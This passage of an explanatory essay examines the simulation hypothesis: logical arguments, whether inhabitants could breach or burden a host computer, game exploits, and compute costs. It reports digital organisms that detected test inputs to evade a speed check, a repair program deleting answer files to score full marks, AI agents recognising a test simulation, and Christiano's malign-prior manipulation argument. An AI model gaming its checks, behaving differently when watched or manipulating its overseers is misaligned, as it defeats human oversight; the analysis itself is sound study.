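They treat the final theory of physics as a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if such a system is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic, some true statements cannot be derived from it. Alfred Tarski proved that it also cannot define its own notion of truth. Faizal and colleagues infer that no algorithm could capture all the facts about the universe. They therefore add to the theory an "external truth predicate", which marks which statements are true and which no algorithm can supply, and propose that it operates in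 nature. Since a computer can only follow an algorithm, they say, it could never simulate a universe like ours.

They also use a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, but overstate it. Chaitin showed that above a certain level of complexity, a formal system cannot prove how complex any particular string is. They write that no statement above a certain level of complexity can be proved or refuted within the system. But any such system can prove that a number equals itself, even if the number is a trillion random digits long and the statement is therefore extremely complex.

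The main objection does not depend on this. In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) says that a computer can run a world without being able to prove everything about it. In the Game of Life, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down, but the program can still run because it only has to keep applying its rule. Redden argues that undecidability would stop a simulation only if the universe had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and that we have no evidence that it does.

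Faizal and colleagues do cite undecidable questions from physics, such as whether a given material has an energy gap, meaning that disturbing it from its lowest state takes some minimum amount of energy. But the proof that no algorithm can always answer this question applies to idealized materials of infinite size, and every laboratory sample is finite. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute argues more generally in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) that nobody could measure physical properties that are uncomputable in this way. A host that has to satisfy only the people inside it would never have to determine them.

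Faizal and colleagues also appeal to an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognize truths that no algorithm can reach. Aaronson challenges people who hold such views to say whether nature contains devices that can solve uncomputable problems and, if so, how they work. No finite experiment could fully establish that a device does this, because an ordinary computer with a long enough table of answers could give the same results. Even if we were sure we had found one, we could rule out only hosts that are ordinary computers. Aaronson has pointed out that a larger universe with uncomputable physics could still simulate ours.

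### Could a universe simulate itself?

Wolpert starts from the opposite assumption, that an ordinary computer with enough memory could calculate anything we can measure. This is a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis. If it is true, no experiment could rule out that all our measurements are the output of a program. Wolpert then proves that any universe containing a computer that can run every possible program could simulate any universe that obeys the thesis.

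A universe might meet both conditions, and then its computer should be able to simulate the universe that contains it. Wolpert shows that this involves no contradiction, even though the computer would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s. It implies that for any calculation that takes a program's code as an input, there is a program that performs that calculation on its own code. A simple example is a program that prints its own code.

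Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the whole universe at time t, if the computer starts with program n and everything else starts in state w. For any chosen time t, Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program n* such that

output of n* when given w = g(t, w, n*)

The program therefore calculates the future of a universe in which it is running. If you start it at noon and ask for the state of the world at 12:01, it might finish years later, and its output would include what the computer was doing at 12:01. The regress is harmless because at 12:01 the simulated computer has only just begun its own calculation. Wolpert says that the people in the simulation would be exact copies of you and that it would be meaningless to ask which one was real. The copies would run behind the original but could not notice the delay.

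The theorem requires a computer whose memory can grow without limit and that is given the exact state of everything else. Wolpert does not claim that our universe allows this, and Lloyd's limits suggest that it does not. The result still refutes the argument that it is logically impossible for a computer to simulate the world that contains it.

Wolpert also describes a case in which the simulators could not observe us. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. Simulators could run a universe this way and would need a secret key to read the results. If they lost the key, the universe would keep running, but nobody outside could find out what was happening in it.

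### Aaronson on what can be tested

In October 2017, newspapers reported that Ringel and Kovrizhin's work on quantum systems had disproved the simulation hypothesis. Aaronson, in *Because you asked*, replied that the hypothesis "has not been falsified; remains unfalsifiable". He pointed out that the host computer could be quantum, or could be classical and spend a trillion years on each second of our lives. The hypothesis can be made to fit any observation if we put no limits on the host.

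Aaronson therefore regards the question whether the world is a simulation as scientifically empty, but he thinks understanding what it would take to simulate the world is the highest aspiration of physics. Bostrom insists that the hypothesis is testable, because simulators could reveal themselves and other evidence could make it more or less probable. He doubts any simple experiment in the near future could settle it, but says the same is true of most theoretical science. The two views are compatible, because an announcement from the simulators could confirm the hypothesis even though no observation could refute every version of it.

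Particular versions of the simulation hypothesis are easier to refute. Aaronson's example is Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which people live in simulations on classical computers that approximate quantum mechanics only when necessary. He suggests that one of the main scientific reasons to build large quantum computers is to test whether we live in that kind of world, and he expects the answer to be no. One of his readers argued that this result would matter most for ancestor-simulations, because their simulators would have our physics and so the same difficulty simulating a large quantum computer on a classical one.

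The opposite result would be harder to interpret. If every quantum computer failed beyond a certain size and engineers could find no ordinary cause, one explanation would be that a classical host had reached its limit. Another would be that quantum theory is wrong about large systems, and physicists would have good reason to investigate that first.

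## Can a program run inside affect the machine outside?

If people found signs that their world runs on a host computer, that discovery would not in itself affect the computer. Whether they could affect it depends on how the simulated world relates to the computer running it.

### The state and the rule

A simulation consists of a state and a rule. The state is a record of everything in the simulated world at one moment, and the rule turns it into the record for the next moment. If s is the state and F is the rule, the host calculates

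next s = F(s)

and then applies F to the result, over and over. In the Game of Life, s is the list of cells that are on, and F is the rule about neighbours. In a simulation of our world, s would include every brain, beach and laptop.

The people inside are part of s. They can affect later states by building houses or writing programs, but everything they do happens through F and never changes it. A program on a simulated laptop is a pattern of charges in simulated chips, which the host updates as data, just as it updates the sand on a beach. If the program erases the laptop's disk, the host's memory then contains a record of an empty disk, but the host's own files don't change.

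Everything that happens inside the simulation trivially affects the machine outside, because the machine's memory changes to record it. An event inside can have further effects only if the machine departs from the rule its designers intended, if the computing has physical by-products, or if someone outside looks at the simulation's state and acts on it.

Designers would normally intend that nothing in s can alter the rest of the host's memory. A breach would occur if some unusual state made the host write a number outside the space set aside for s. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so the misplaced number might overwrite part of F. The risk is probably greater if the host saves work by carrying out a simulated chip's instructions directly instead of simulating its transistors. The host then has to interpret whatever code people inside write, which gives its designers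 more chances to make a mistake.

A simulated program can affect the host through by-products of the computation, even if the simulator makes no mistake. Computing takes time and real machines give off heat, and both can depend on s. For example, Hashlife runs repetitive patterns in the Game of Life far faster than disorderly ones. People inside could therefore slow the host or warm the room it stands in.

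Events inside a simulation can also affect the world outside without any mistake, if someone outside sees them and responds. In Moravec's story, Newway read a message on a screen and changed the program. Bostrom's simulators, who track people's beliefs and edit the brains of anyone who notices an error, would also be acting on what they read in the simulation's state.

People inside would find it hard to recognize a faulty rule. In the standard Game of Life, a cell that is off turns on when exactly three of its neighbours are on. Suppose Newway had mistyped the rule, so that cells in one column also turned on with six. The Cellticks would find that this column had its own physics, and they might build useful machines there. They could not discover that Newway had meant something else, because s contains no record of Newway's intentions. According to an article on GE's website, Tegmark said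 that a character in a computer game would eventually find that the rules seemed "completely rigid and mathematical". The same would be true of a game with bugs. An irregular fault, such as a memory cell that occasionally flips, would look like chance, which physicists already accept in events such as radioactive decay.

A few faults would be harder to mistake for physics. Aaronson says he would have to reconsider if everyone saw the error screen of a crashed Windows computer across the sky, though he doesn't expect this. An error screen would be persuasive because it carries information about the machine, unlike a strange new regularity in nature.

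### Video games that run other games

People have already used events inside a video game to take over the machine running it. According to *Decaying Plastic Play*, the streamer SethBling posted a video on 28 March 2016 of the 1990 game *Super Mario World* turning into *Flappy Bird*, a phone game from 2013. Without modifying the cartridge or the console, SethBling used ordinary play to put 331 bytes of new code into the console's memory, and the console ran it. Hackett (2016), in *This 'Super Mario World' Hacker Wins*, stresses that SethBling did this by hand. Digital Trends' *Super Mario World exploit transforms game into Flappy Bird* lists earlier versions that relied on emulation technology for precision. These turned the same game into *Pong* and *Snake* in 2014 and the original *Super Mario Bros.* in 2015.

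This is a breach, but people outside the game, not Mario, worked out how to do it. Players had studied the game's code, and Popular Science's *Super Mario and Flappy Bird Hacked Together Into One Game* says that SethBling worked out every move beforehand in notes. Players could also restart the game whenever an attempt failed.

A scientist living in Mario's world would have none of these advantages. They could not tell from the scenery that a processor exists, or which numbers it would treat as instructions. There are about 10^797 different strings of 331 bytes. Many would have some effect if the console ran them, but hardly any would produce something as orderly as *Flappy Bird*, and most failures would probably freeze the world, including the scientist.

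A similar feat in 2015 involved machines running inside one another. Kotaku's *Now Pokemon Can Play Twitch* reports that a team at a charity event took control of a copy of *Pokémon Red*, and from there of the Super Game Boy, an adapter that lets a Super Nintendo console play Game Boy games, and then of the console itself. The game ended up displaying live chat from the streaming site Twitch. This is the closest real counterpart to the escape through nested simulations that Yampolskiy describes, and it shows that an extra layer does not always stop a breach. However, all the layers were commercial products that people outside could buy and take apart.

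### Evolved creatures that found bugs

Searches that use no information about the code have also found flaws. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 of the 90 stories sent in by researchers who run evolution on computers. In a typical experiment, a program generates many candidate designs, scores them, makes slightly altered copies of the best, and repeats the process for many generations.

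Most of the flaws in the collection affected only the simulated world. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks that swam in simulated water. The program calculated their motion in steps, using a simple method whose errors grew when something moved quickly. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Others knocked two corners of their bodies together, and a bug in the handling of collisions threw them into the air.

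In a later experiment by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the flaw came from using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, a shortcut meant to save computation. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and the long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the program registered a collision. The program then pushed those cells out with a strong force, so the creatures vibrated quickly along the surface. A host that uses detail on demand would have the same weakness, because how it computed would depend on what people inside did.

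Robert Feldt tried to evolve a system for braking planes on an aircraft carrier. Some solutions applied forces so large that the number no longer fitted in memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. In the arcade game *Q\*bert*, an evolved player found moves after which the first level never ended and the points kept coming. It scored nearly a million, against a previous record of about 24,000 for such programs. The game's original developers, who had made a different version, had not known of the bug even after decades of play. A flaw can therefore stay hidden for a long time in a world that many people have explored, which is a reason not to conclude much from nobody having seen a glitch in ours.

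None of these flaws gave the creatures any control over the host machine. A swimmer gained energy from nowhere by twitching, but the program still stored every number in the memory reserved for it. Intelligent swimmers would have considered the effect a law of physics and used it to power engines.

Two cases in the collection went further. Researchers used an evolutionary program called GenProg to repair faulty software, and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the scoring program gave every candidate full marks. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. An evolved player won many games by requesting a square extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their records of the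 board to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed.

Neither case involved breaking out of a sealed simulated world. GenProg's candidates were ordinary programs that could already delete files. The tic-tac-toe programs had to read their opponent's moves and act on them, so an opponent's output was enough to crash them.

Charles Ofria, one of the contributors, saw something similar with digital organisms that copied themselves. Ofria wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster, so the system tested each mutant separately and eliminated any that were faster than their parents. Copying rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs random, and the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so that some of them passed. The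 computer did what Ofria had programmed it to do, but the organisms changed the outcome because a procedure outside their world measured them and acted on the result.

Adrian Thompson's experiment shows that a blind search can exploit physical effects that circuit diagrams leave out. Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the temperature of the laboratory. It performed worse when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, apparently because those parts had been influencing it electromagnetically. The search could make use of such effects because Thompson tested every candidate on the chip itself. A host's heat and electric fields would be useful to people inside a simulation only if they altered s.

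The collection is a hand-picked set of good stories, so we cannot tell from it how often simulations have flaws that something inside can use. AI systems have since recognized simulations from their defects. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looking after a simulated crew inferred from faulty readings and other errors that their world was not real, and the researchers had to correct the simulation.

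The evolved creatures also got a score after every attempt, but people trying to reach a host would not. A twitch that made a swimmer faster also gave it more offspring, so the next generation could improve on it. If an experiment in our world changed a number in an unrelated part of the host's memory, nobody here would see any difference, and the experimenters would have no reason to repeat it. Trial and error can therefore find flaws that change the simulated world, but it can't home in on flaws whose only effects are outside. This weakens Yampolskiy's argument from the fact that most software has bugs, because people are most likely to find bugs that affect only their own world.

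### Learning how a machine works

People who understood the host might not need trial and error. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much can be learned about a computing machine by observing it and interfering with it. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the processor of an early Atari games console, which has 3,510 transistors, to see whether those methods would explain a system that engineers already understood completely.

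Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope and rebuilt it in software, wire by wire. This let Jonas and Kording change anything in the simulation and read the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. The recordings produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. They recorded the chip while it started up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

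Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain, so Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games and not for others. The chip's transistors do simple jobs, such as adding numbers, that have no special connection with any one game, though a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that it had a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

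The other methods did little better. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. Areas of the chip had rhythms that resembled brain waves but were side effects of the computation. A technique for inferring which parts influence which others got some connections right and missed others. Another, which summarized the whole chip's activity in six patterns, detected the clock that paces the processor and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but these did not explain how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording say their results fell "well short of what we would call a satisfying understanding".

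They acknowledge that a brain differs from a processor in many ways, that they used only three games, and that they recorded only the start of each. They suggest that removing transistors might have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The experiment shows that complete data and control are not enough to understand a machine without methods suited to how it is organized. It does not show that nobody could work out an unfamiliar chip.

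People inside a simulation would have neither the data nor the control, just as the characters in *Donkey Kong* cannot measure a voltage or remove a transistor. Physicists can learn F, but many different machines could carry it out. *Donkey Kong* follows the same rules on the original console and on Jonas and Kording's simulated chip, and nothing in the game would reveal which was running it.

Only a fault could reveal something about the machine, and most faults might not help. For about 89% of the transistors that Jonas and Kording removed, either all three test games still started or none did. People inside would notice little in the first case and would not exist in the second. This is only a rough guide, since they checked whether each game started and not whether it later went wrong.

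### Influence without a flaw

People inside a simulation might affect the outside world even if the host machine had no flaws to exploit. Greene's researcher, who simulates the First World War many times to find out what caused it, will draw conclusions from what the simulated generals do and may act on those conclusions. The generals would then influence the researcher's world without knowing that it exists. To influence it deliberately, they would need some idea of who was reading the results and why.

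Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that beings inside a computation might be able to affect the machine outside. His argument concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, an idealized method of prediction that gives simpler hypotheses a higher initial probability (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). Every possible program is treated as a hypothesis about where some data come from. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^-n, so each extra bit halves its weight. The forecaster discards programs whose output disagrees with the data so far and predicts what comes next from the weights of the rest. Neth notes that the weights depend on which kind of computer the programs are written for, and that no computer can calculate the prior exactly, so a real forecaster could only approximate it.

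Suppose a forecaster uses this method to predict a camera's readings and makes important decisions based on the predictions. One program that fits the data simulates the forecaster's own universe and reads off what the camera records. The program needs many bits to pick out that camera from everything else.

Other programs simulate universes with very simple laws, and some of those universes will eventually contain intelligent life. Each program also has a rule for producing output, such as repeatedly printing the state of one cell in the Game of Life. Christiano thinks that the inhabitants could work out that their universe is a short program and make good guesses about where its output comes from. They could also simulate other civilizations to learn who uses such forecasts and for what. Then they could arrange matter at the likely places so that the output matched the camera's readings.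 The forecaster would keep trusting the program as long as its output was right. At an important moment, the inhabitants could make it output something false to get the forecaster to do what they wanted.

The inhabitants' influence would depend on the lengths of the programs. Suppose a 1,000-bit camera program and a 990-bit inhabited program both fit all the data so far. The inhabited program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the camera program, so the forecaster will be 99.9% confident in whatever its inhabitants write next. If the inhabited program were ten bits longer than the camera program, it would get only 0.1% of the weight. Christiano expects inhabited programs to do well because their inhabitants can choose places that are easy to specify, while the camera's place is arbitrary. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument step by step and concludes that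 the prior is malign.

The host applies F correctly and produces the output it was designed to produce. But the forecaster is misled, because the calculation contains people with aims of their own and the forecaster acts on the calculation's output.

Christiano later retold the argument from the inside, in a discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. Our distant descendants discover that our physics fits into a tiny program of the kind a civilization defining a universal prior would use. They spend a very small part of their resources on extreme physics experiments and enormous structures, hoping that somebody's calculation reads them. The narrator admits that they "never get any feedback about whether any of this works."

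In the response, the critic objects that the inhabitants could not know enough to try. The instructions that produce the output are separate from those that run the world, so no observation inside can reveal them. In the critic's example, there are 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, which makes about 1.5 × 10^38 combinations. The inhabitants have no reason to prefer one combination to another, however intelligent they are. A giant beacon that seems important to them is no more likely to affect the output than anything else.

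Christiano agrees that the inhabitants cannot find out the output rule, but replies that they do not need to. They can write their message in many places at once and ignore rules that nobody could influence. They also only have to do better than a rule that happens to read one ordinary camera on Earth, which is itself extraordinarily unlikely. This is a reasonable answer to the critic's point about chance, because the forecaster's trust depends on how the two kinds of program compare. But the inhabitants would still be writing to a forecaster they could not detect, through a channel they could not test, and hoping that somebody was using this method of prediction to decide something important.

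## Could heavy computing inside strain or end a simulation?

Christiano's imagined civilization depends on somebody outside reading its message, but people in a simulated world can use up the host's computing time without any reader, because the host has to do some work for every program they run. The more computers they build, the more computing power their world requires, and the simulators may eventually decide that it is not worth running.

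### What our computers would cost a host

The work needed to simulate one operation depends on how the host imitates the machine. The accurate Nintendo emulator in *Simulation Inferences* uses nearly 900 processor cycles for each cycle of the console. Programmers can often reduce this work greatly. QEMU, an emulator written by Fabrice Bellard, translates the imitated machine's instructions in chunks and stores the translations for reuse. Some programs run almost as fast this way as on the real machine.

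Bostrom leaves present computers out of his estimate because he considers them negligible, but he allows in a footnote that machines might one day take more computing to simulate than brains do. We can roughly check how close that point is. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (Epoch AI, January 2026) puts the combined capacity of the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. An H100, made by Nvidia, can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the total is about 3 × 10^22. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that this kind of capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace held through 2026, the total is now about 8 × 10^22 operations per second, which is a tenth of what eight billion brains need at Bostrom's lower figure and a ten-thousandth at his higher one.

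Bitcoin mining adds to the load from AI chips. Turchin and colleagues put mining at about 10^23 floating-point operations per second in 2019, but the conversion is rough because miners do not use floating-point operations. The mining network has grown at least tenfold since then, and by the same conversion it may already need more computing than all living brains would at Bostrom's lower figure.

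The level of detail matters even more. Bostrom allows that the host may have to simulate computers down to their individual logic elements. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors and runs at about 1.8 billion cycles per second. A host that updated every transistor on every cycle would need 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second for each chip, and about 6 × 10^27 for all the AI chips. An efficient host would skip transistors that weren't switching, so the real figure would be lower.

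| What the host computes | Operations per simulated second |
|---|---|
| AI chips, one host operation for each chip operation | 8 × 10^22 |
| Bitcoin mining in 2019 | 10^23 |
| Eight billion brains, Bostrom's lower figure | 8 × 10^23 |
| Eight billion brains, Bostrom's higher figure | 8 × 10^26 |
| AI chips, every transistor on every cycle | 6 × 10^27 |
| One planet-sized computer, running at full capacity | 10^42 |

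Simulating our machines may therefore already take more computing than simulating our brains, or far less. But even the largest figure for the AI chips is less than a hundred-trillionth of what Bostrom's planet-sized computer can do.

Growth could change that. If computing keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, about 60% of all the computing ever done takes place in the latest twelve months, so ending a run one year earlier would save simulators more than half of the work caused by its machines. At that rate, AI chips would need as much computing as all living brains in two and a half years at the lower figure, and in less than ten at the higher one. The electricity supply would probably slow this growth first. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 15 million H100s would draw more than 10 gigawatts. At the same efficiency, chips that matched the higher figure would draw about 270,000 gigawatts,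 more than ten times humanity's current energy use.

### Simulations inside simulations

Turchin and colleagues cite Greene's warning that nested simulations quickly lead to a "computational explosion". They expect a newly created superintelligent AI to cause one too, since it might run simulations containing further AIs that run their own. They think demand on the host would then grow faster than exponentially.

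Nesting simulations more deeply does not by itself increase the load on the host. Suppose we used a data centre to simulate a world whose people built their own data centre and simulated another world on it. The host would have to simulate only our data centre. The deeper worlds would be programs running there, and its chips would perform the same number of operations per second however many worlds ran on them. The overhead would instead reduce the computing capacity available to the deeper worlds. If each level needed ten operations to produce one for the level inside it, the third world down would get a thousandth of our data centre's capacity. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* concludes that the levels must run out, because at some depth too little computing is left to support a complex civilization.

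The load on the host therefore depends on how much hardware the people in the first simulated world build and use. One reason to build a lot of it would be to run simulations of their own. A host that computes detail only on demand needs almost no computing for a lifeless planet, but if people turned that planet into a computer, the host would need 10^42 operations for each simulated second. That is about 10^15 times what eight billion brains need at Bostrom's higher figure. Simulators could avoid some of this work by intercepting a nested simulation and running it directly on their own machine. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard mention this possibility, but say that the host would still perform more than one operation for each simulated one.

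Turchin and colleagues also use nesting to explain why we find ourselves in the 21st century. A simulated 23rd-century civilization could run thousands of simulations of the 22nd century, each of which could run thousands of the 21st, so there would be millions of simulated 21st centuries. The chain would stop at about our time because we cannot yet run such simulations. But the outermost host has to do the computing for every level, including the enormous computers of the simulated 23rd century. Simulators who wanted millions of copies of our period could run far more of them on the same hardware by simulating it directly.

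### Why people inside would not notice a slow host

Suppose the simulators assign our world a millionth of a planet-sized computer's capacity, or 10^36 operations per second. While the host simulates little except brains, it can run 40 years of our history every second, even at Bostrom's higher estimate of the operations a brain performs per second. If we then built a planet-sized computer and ran it at full capacity, the host would need about 12 days to simulate each second of our time.

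We would not notice a uniform slowdown, because simulated clocks and brains advance only when the host updates the state of the world. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard explain that people can compare the speed of one process only with that of another in the same world.

The slowdown has to be uniform to go unnoticed. If the host slowed only around large data centres, clocks there would fall behind clocks elsewhere, and the engineers who synchronize them would notice. People's minds also have to be part of the simulation. Someone playing a video game sees it stutter because their brain does not run on the console.

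Running out of memory would be harder to hide than running short of time. A host that is short of time can take longer, but one that cannot store the state of the world has to lose part of it or stop. Branwen wonders whether there might be a grand version of Linux's "OOM Killer", which ends a program when the machine runs out of memory. All the storage devices on Earth probably hold about 10^23 bits, which ten grams of ordinary matter could store at one bit per atomic nucleus.

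A slow host would also expose its simulated world to more accidents outside. According to Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard, slowdowns multiply through nested levels. If two levels each ran a thousand times slower than the level computing them, an 80-year life would take 80 million years in the unsimulated world. Whole civilizations could rise and fall there in that time, and any of them might switch the machine off. Turchin and colleagues instead expect simulated time to usually run faster than the simulators' time, just as years pass in a novel that someone reads in one night. In that case, few accidents would happen outside during a simulated lifetime. The same world could go through both conditions. In the giant-computer example above, the simulated world runs more than a billion times faster than the simulators' time before its people build the computer, and about a million times slower afterwards.

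### What simulators might do about the expense

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that simulating even one mature civilization might take too much computing, since the simulators in the unsimulated world would have to supply it for every level of simulation. If so, we should expect them to end our simulation when we are about to reach maturity.

Bostrom's 2025 FAQ says that simulators could also stop a simulated civilization from using too much computing power, or end it shortly after it started to do so. He adds that ending the civilization would not necessarily mean ending the people in it. As a result, most civilizations might be "leaf nodes", which are simulated but never run genuine simulations of their own. Bostrom makes an exception for an unsimulated universe that allows infinite computation, where nobody would need to economize.

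Simulators who want to save computing have a reason to step in, or at least to spare the people. If a planet-sized computer needs 10^15 times as much computing as everyone's brains, preventing its construction would save almost as much computing as ending the world. To the people inside, the simulators' interference might look like an engineering problem that nobody could solve. But interference would spoil the later part of the run for simulators who study history. They might prefer to end it, as Greene argues they would if their subjects' history diverged from an unsimulated one. They would lose little by ending it if they were interested only in the period before maturity.

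Turchin and colleagues think shutdown is the likely outcome. They list ten ways a simulation might end, in rough order of probability, and put overloading the simulators' computers first, ahead of glitches, accidents and loss of interest. They reason that simulations needing less computing should be the most numerous, and that demand for computing from inside them is bound to grow. They also think many simulators would want to study how a civilization creates its first superintelligent AI. Ending such a simulation before that moment would waste it, but running it long afterwards would take an enormous amount of computing, so they expect shutdown soon after. They expect all the most likely kinds of simulation to end within a few hundred years, except those that aim to bring the dead back to life.

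Turchin and colleagues say that termination through overload "inevitably follows" from the simulation argument, which is too strong. The argument depends on simulators being able to run many histories, but not on how they treat a run that starts to need much more computing. Instead of ending the run, they could let it slow down, limit its computers or take over some of its computing. Turchin and colleagues also suggest that shutdown might not be a disaster, because simulators might move the people to an afterlife simulation. This would still take a lot of computing, but far less than a world of nested simulations, and the simulators could run it slowly.

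Greene, quoted by Turchin and colleagues, also argues that a civilization about to run ancestor-simulations could avoid the extra computing by programming each one to end before its inhabitants start their own, but that doing so would give it evidence that its own simulators had made the same choice. This inference depends on the simulators resembling the civilization they simulate. If ours are aliens, our decisions are weaker evidence of theirs, though Turchin and colleagues suggest that any careful reasoner might follow the same logic. They also think some civilizations would run simulations despite the risk of being shut down.

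### Early endings and the trilemma

Suppose one unsimulated civilization runs a million ancestor-simulations and ends each one just before maturity. Nearly everyone with experiences like ours would then be simulated, which is the third claim of the trilemma. Ending the simulations early does not reduce the number of simulated people in the formula, which includes only people who live before maturity. It also avoids the heavy computing that would leave simulated people in the minority, according to Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's calculation.

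But almost none of these million and one civilizations would ever mature. The FAQ words the first claim as saying that our species is very likely to go extinct before maturity, which would be nearly true of us unless the simulators keep the people alive after the run ends. This does not make the formula's version of the claim true, because f_P has to count only unsimulated civilizations.

Early endings therefore reverse one of Bostrom's reasons for optimism. He wrote that we might hope we are simulated, because that would make it less likely that civilizations like ours generally die out. But if expense leads simulators to end their runs before the simulated civilizations mature, he says, our best hope is that the second claim is true. Civilizations would then often mature but almost never simulate their ancestors, so we would probably be unsimulated and have a reasonable chance of maturing.

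They also affect what we could conclude from running ancestor-simulations ourselves. Bostrom argued in 2003 that this would be strong evidence against the first two claims, so we would have to conclude that we are simulated. But if simulators always stopped their subjects before they could run ancestor-simulations, only unsimulated civilizations would ever run them, so running one would show that we were unsimulated. A few exceptions would restore his conclusion. If the simulators in the example let one history in a thousand continue, a thousand simulated civilizations could run ancestor-simulations for every unsimulated one that did.

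### What the lack of a crash tells us

Some writers have proposed deliberately burdening the host to get the simulators' attention or to crash the simulation. Yampolskiy notes that Bitcoin mining has had no such effect and suggests it may not be demanding enough.

Mining is at least hard for a host to fake. Miners try one number after another in a fixed formula until the result falls below a set limit. Nobody knows a much faster way to find such a number, but anyone can check one almost instantly. The host therefore probably has to do the search, unless the simulators know a weakness in the formula that we do not.

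Even so, the absence of any visible effect is weak evidence about the host. At 10^23 operations per second, mining would use one part in 10^19 of the capacity of a planet-sized computer that ran our world in real time. A much smaller host might be strained, but if it slowed down as a result, we could not tell.

Branwen thinks that the more computing we do without disaster, the more confident we should be that we are not simulated. He also thinks we will keep doing more for ordinary economic reasons, and that it would be terrible to hold back out of fear of a "Divine Programmer". His first point is right if our survival counts as evidence, which is disputed, but the effect is small. Suppose someone is 50% confident that we are simulated and thinks the host would fail at some load between 10^24 and 10^50 operations per second, with each power of ten equally likely. If our computing passed 10^25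 without disaster, this person should lower their confidence to about 49%. If they thought the host would just slow down, their confidence should not change.
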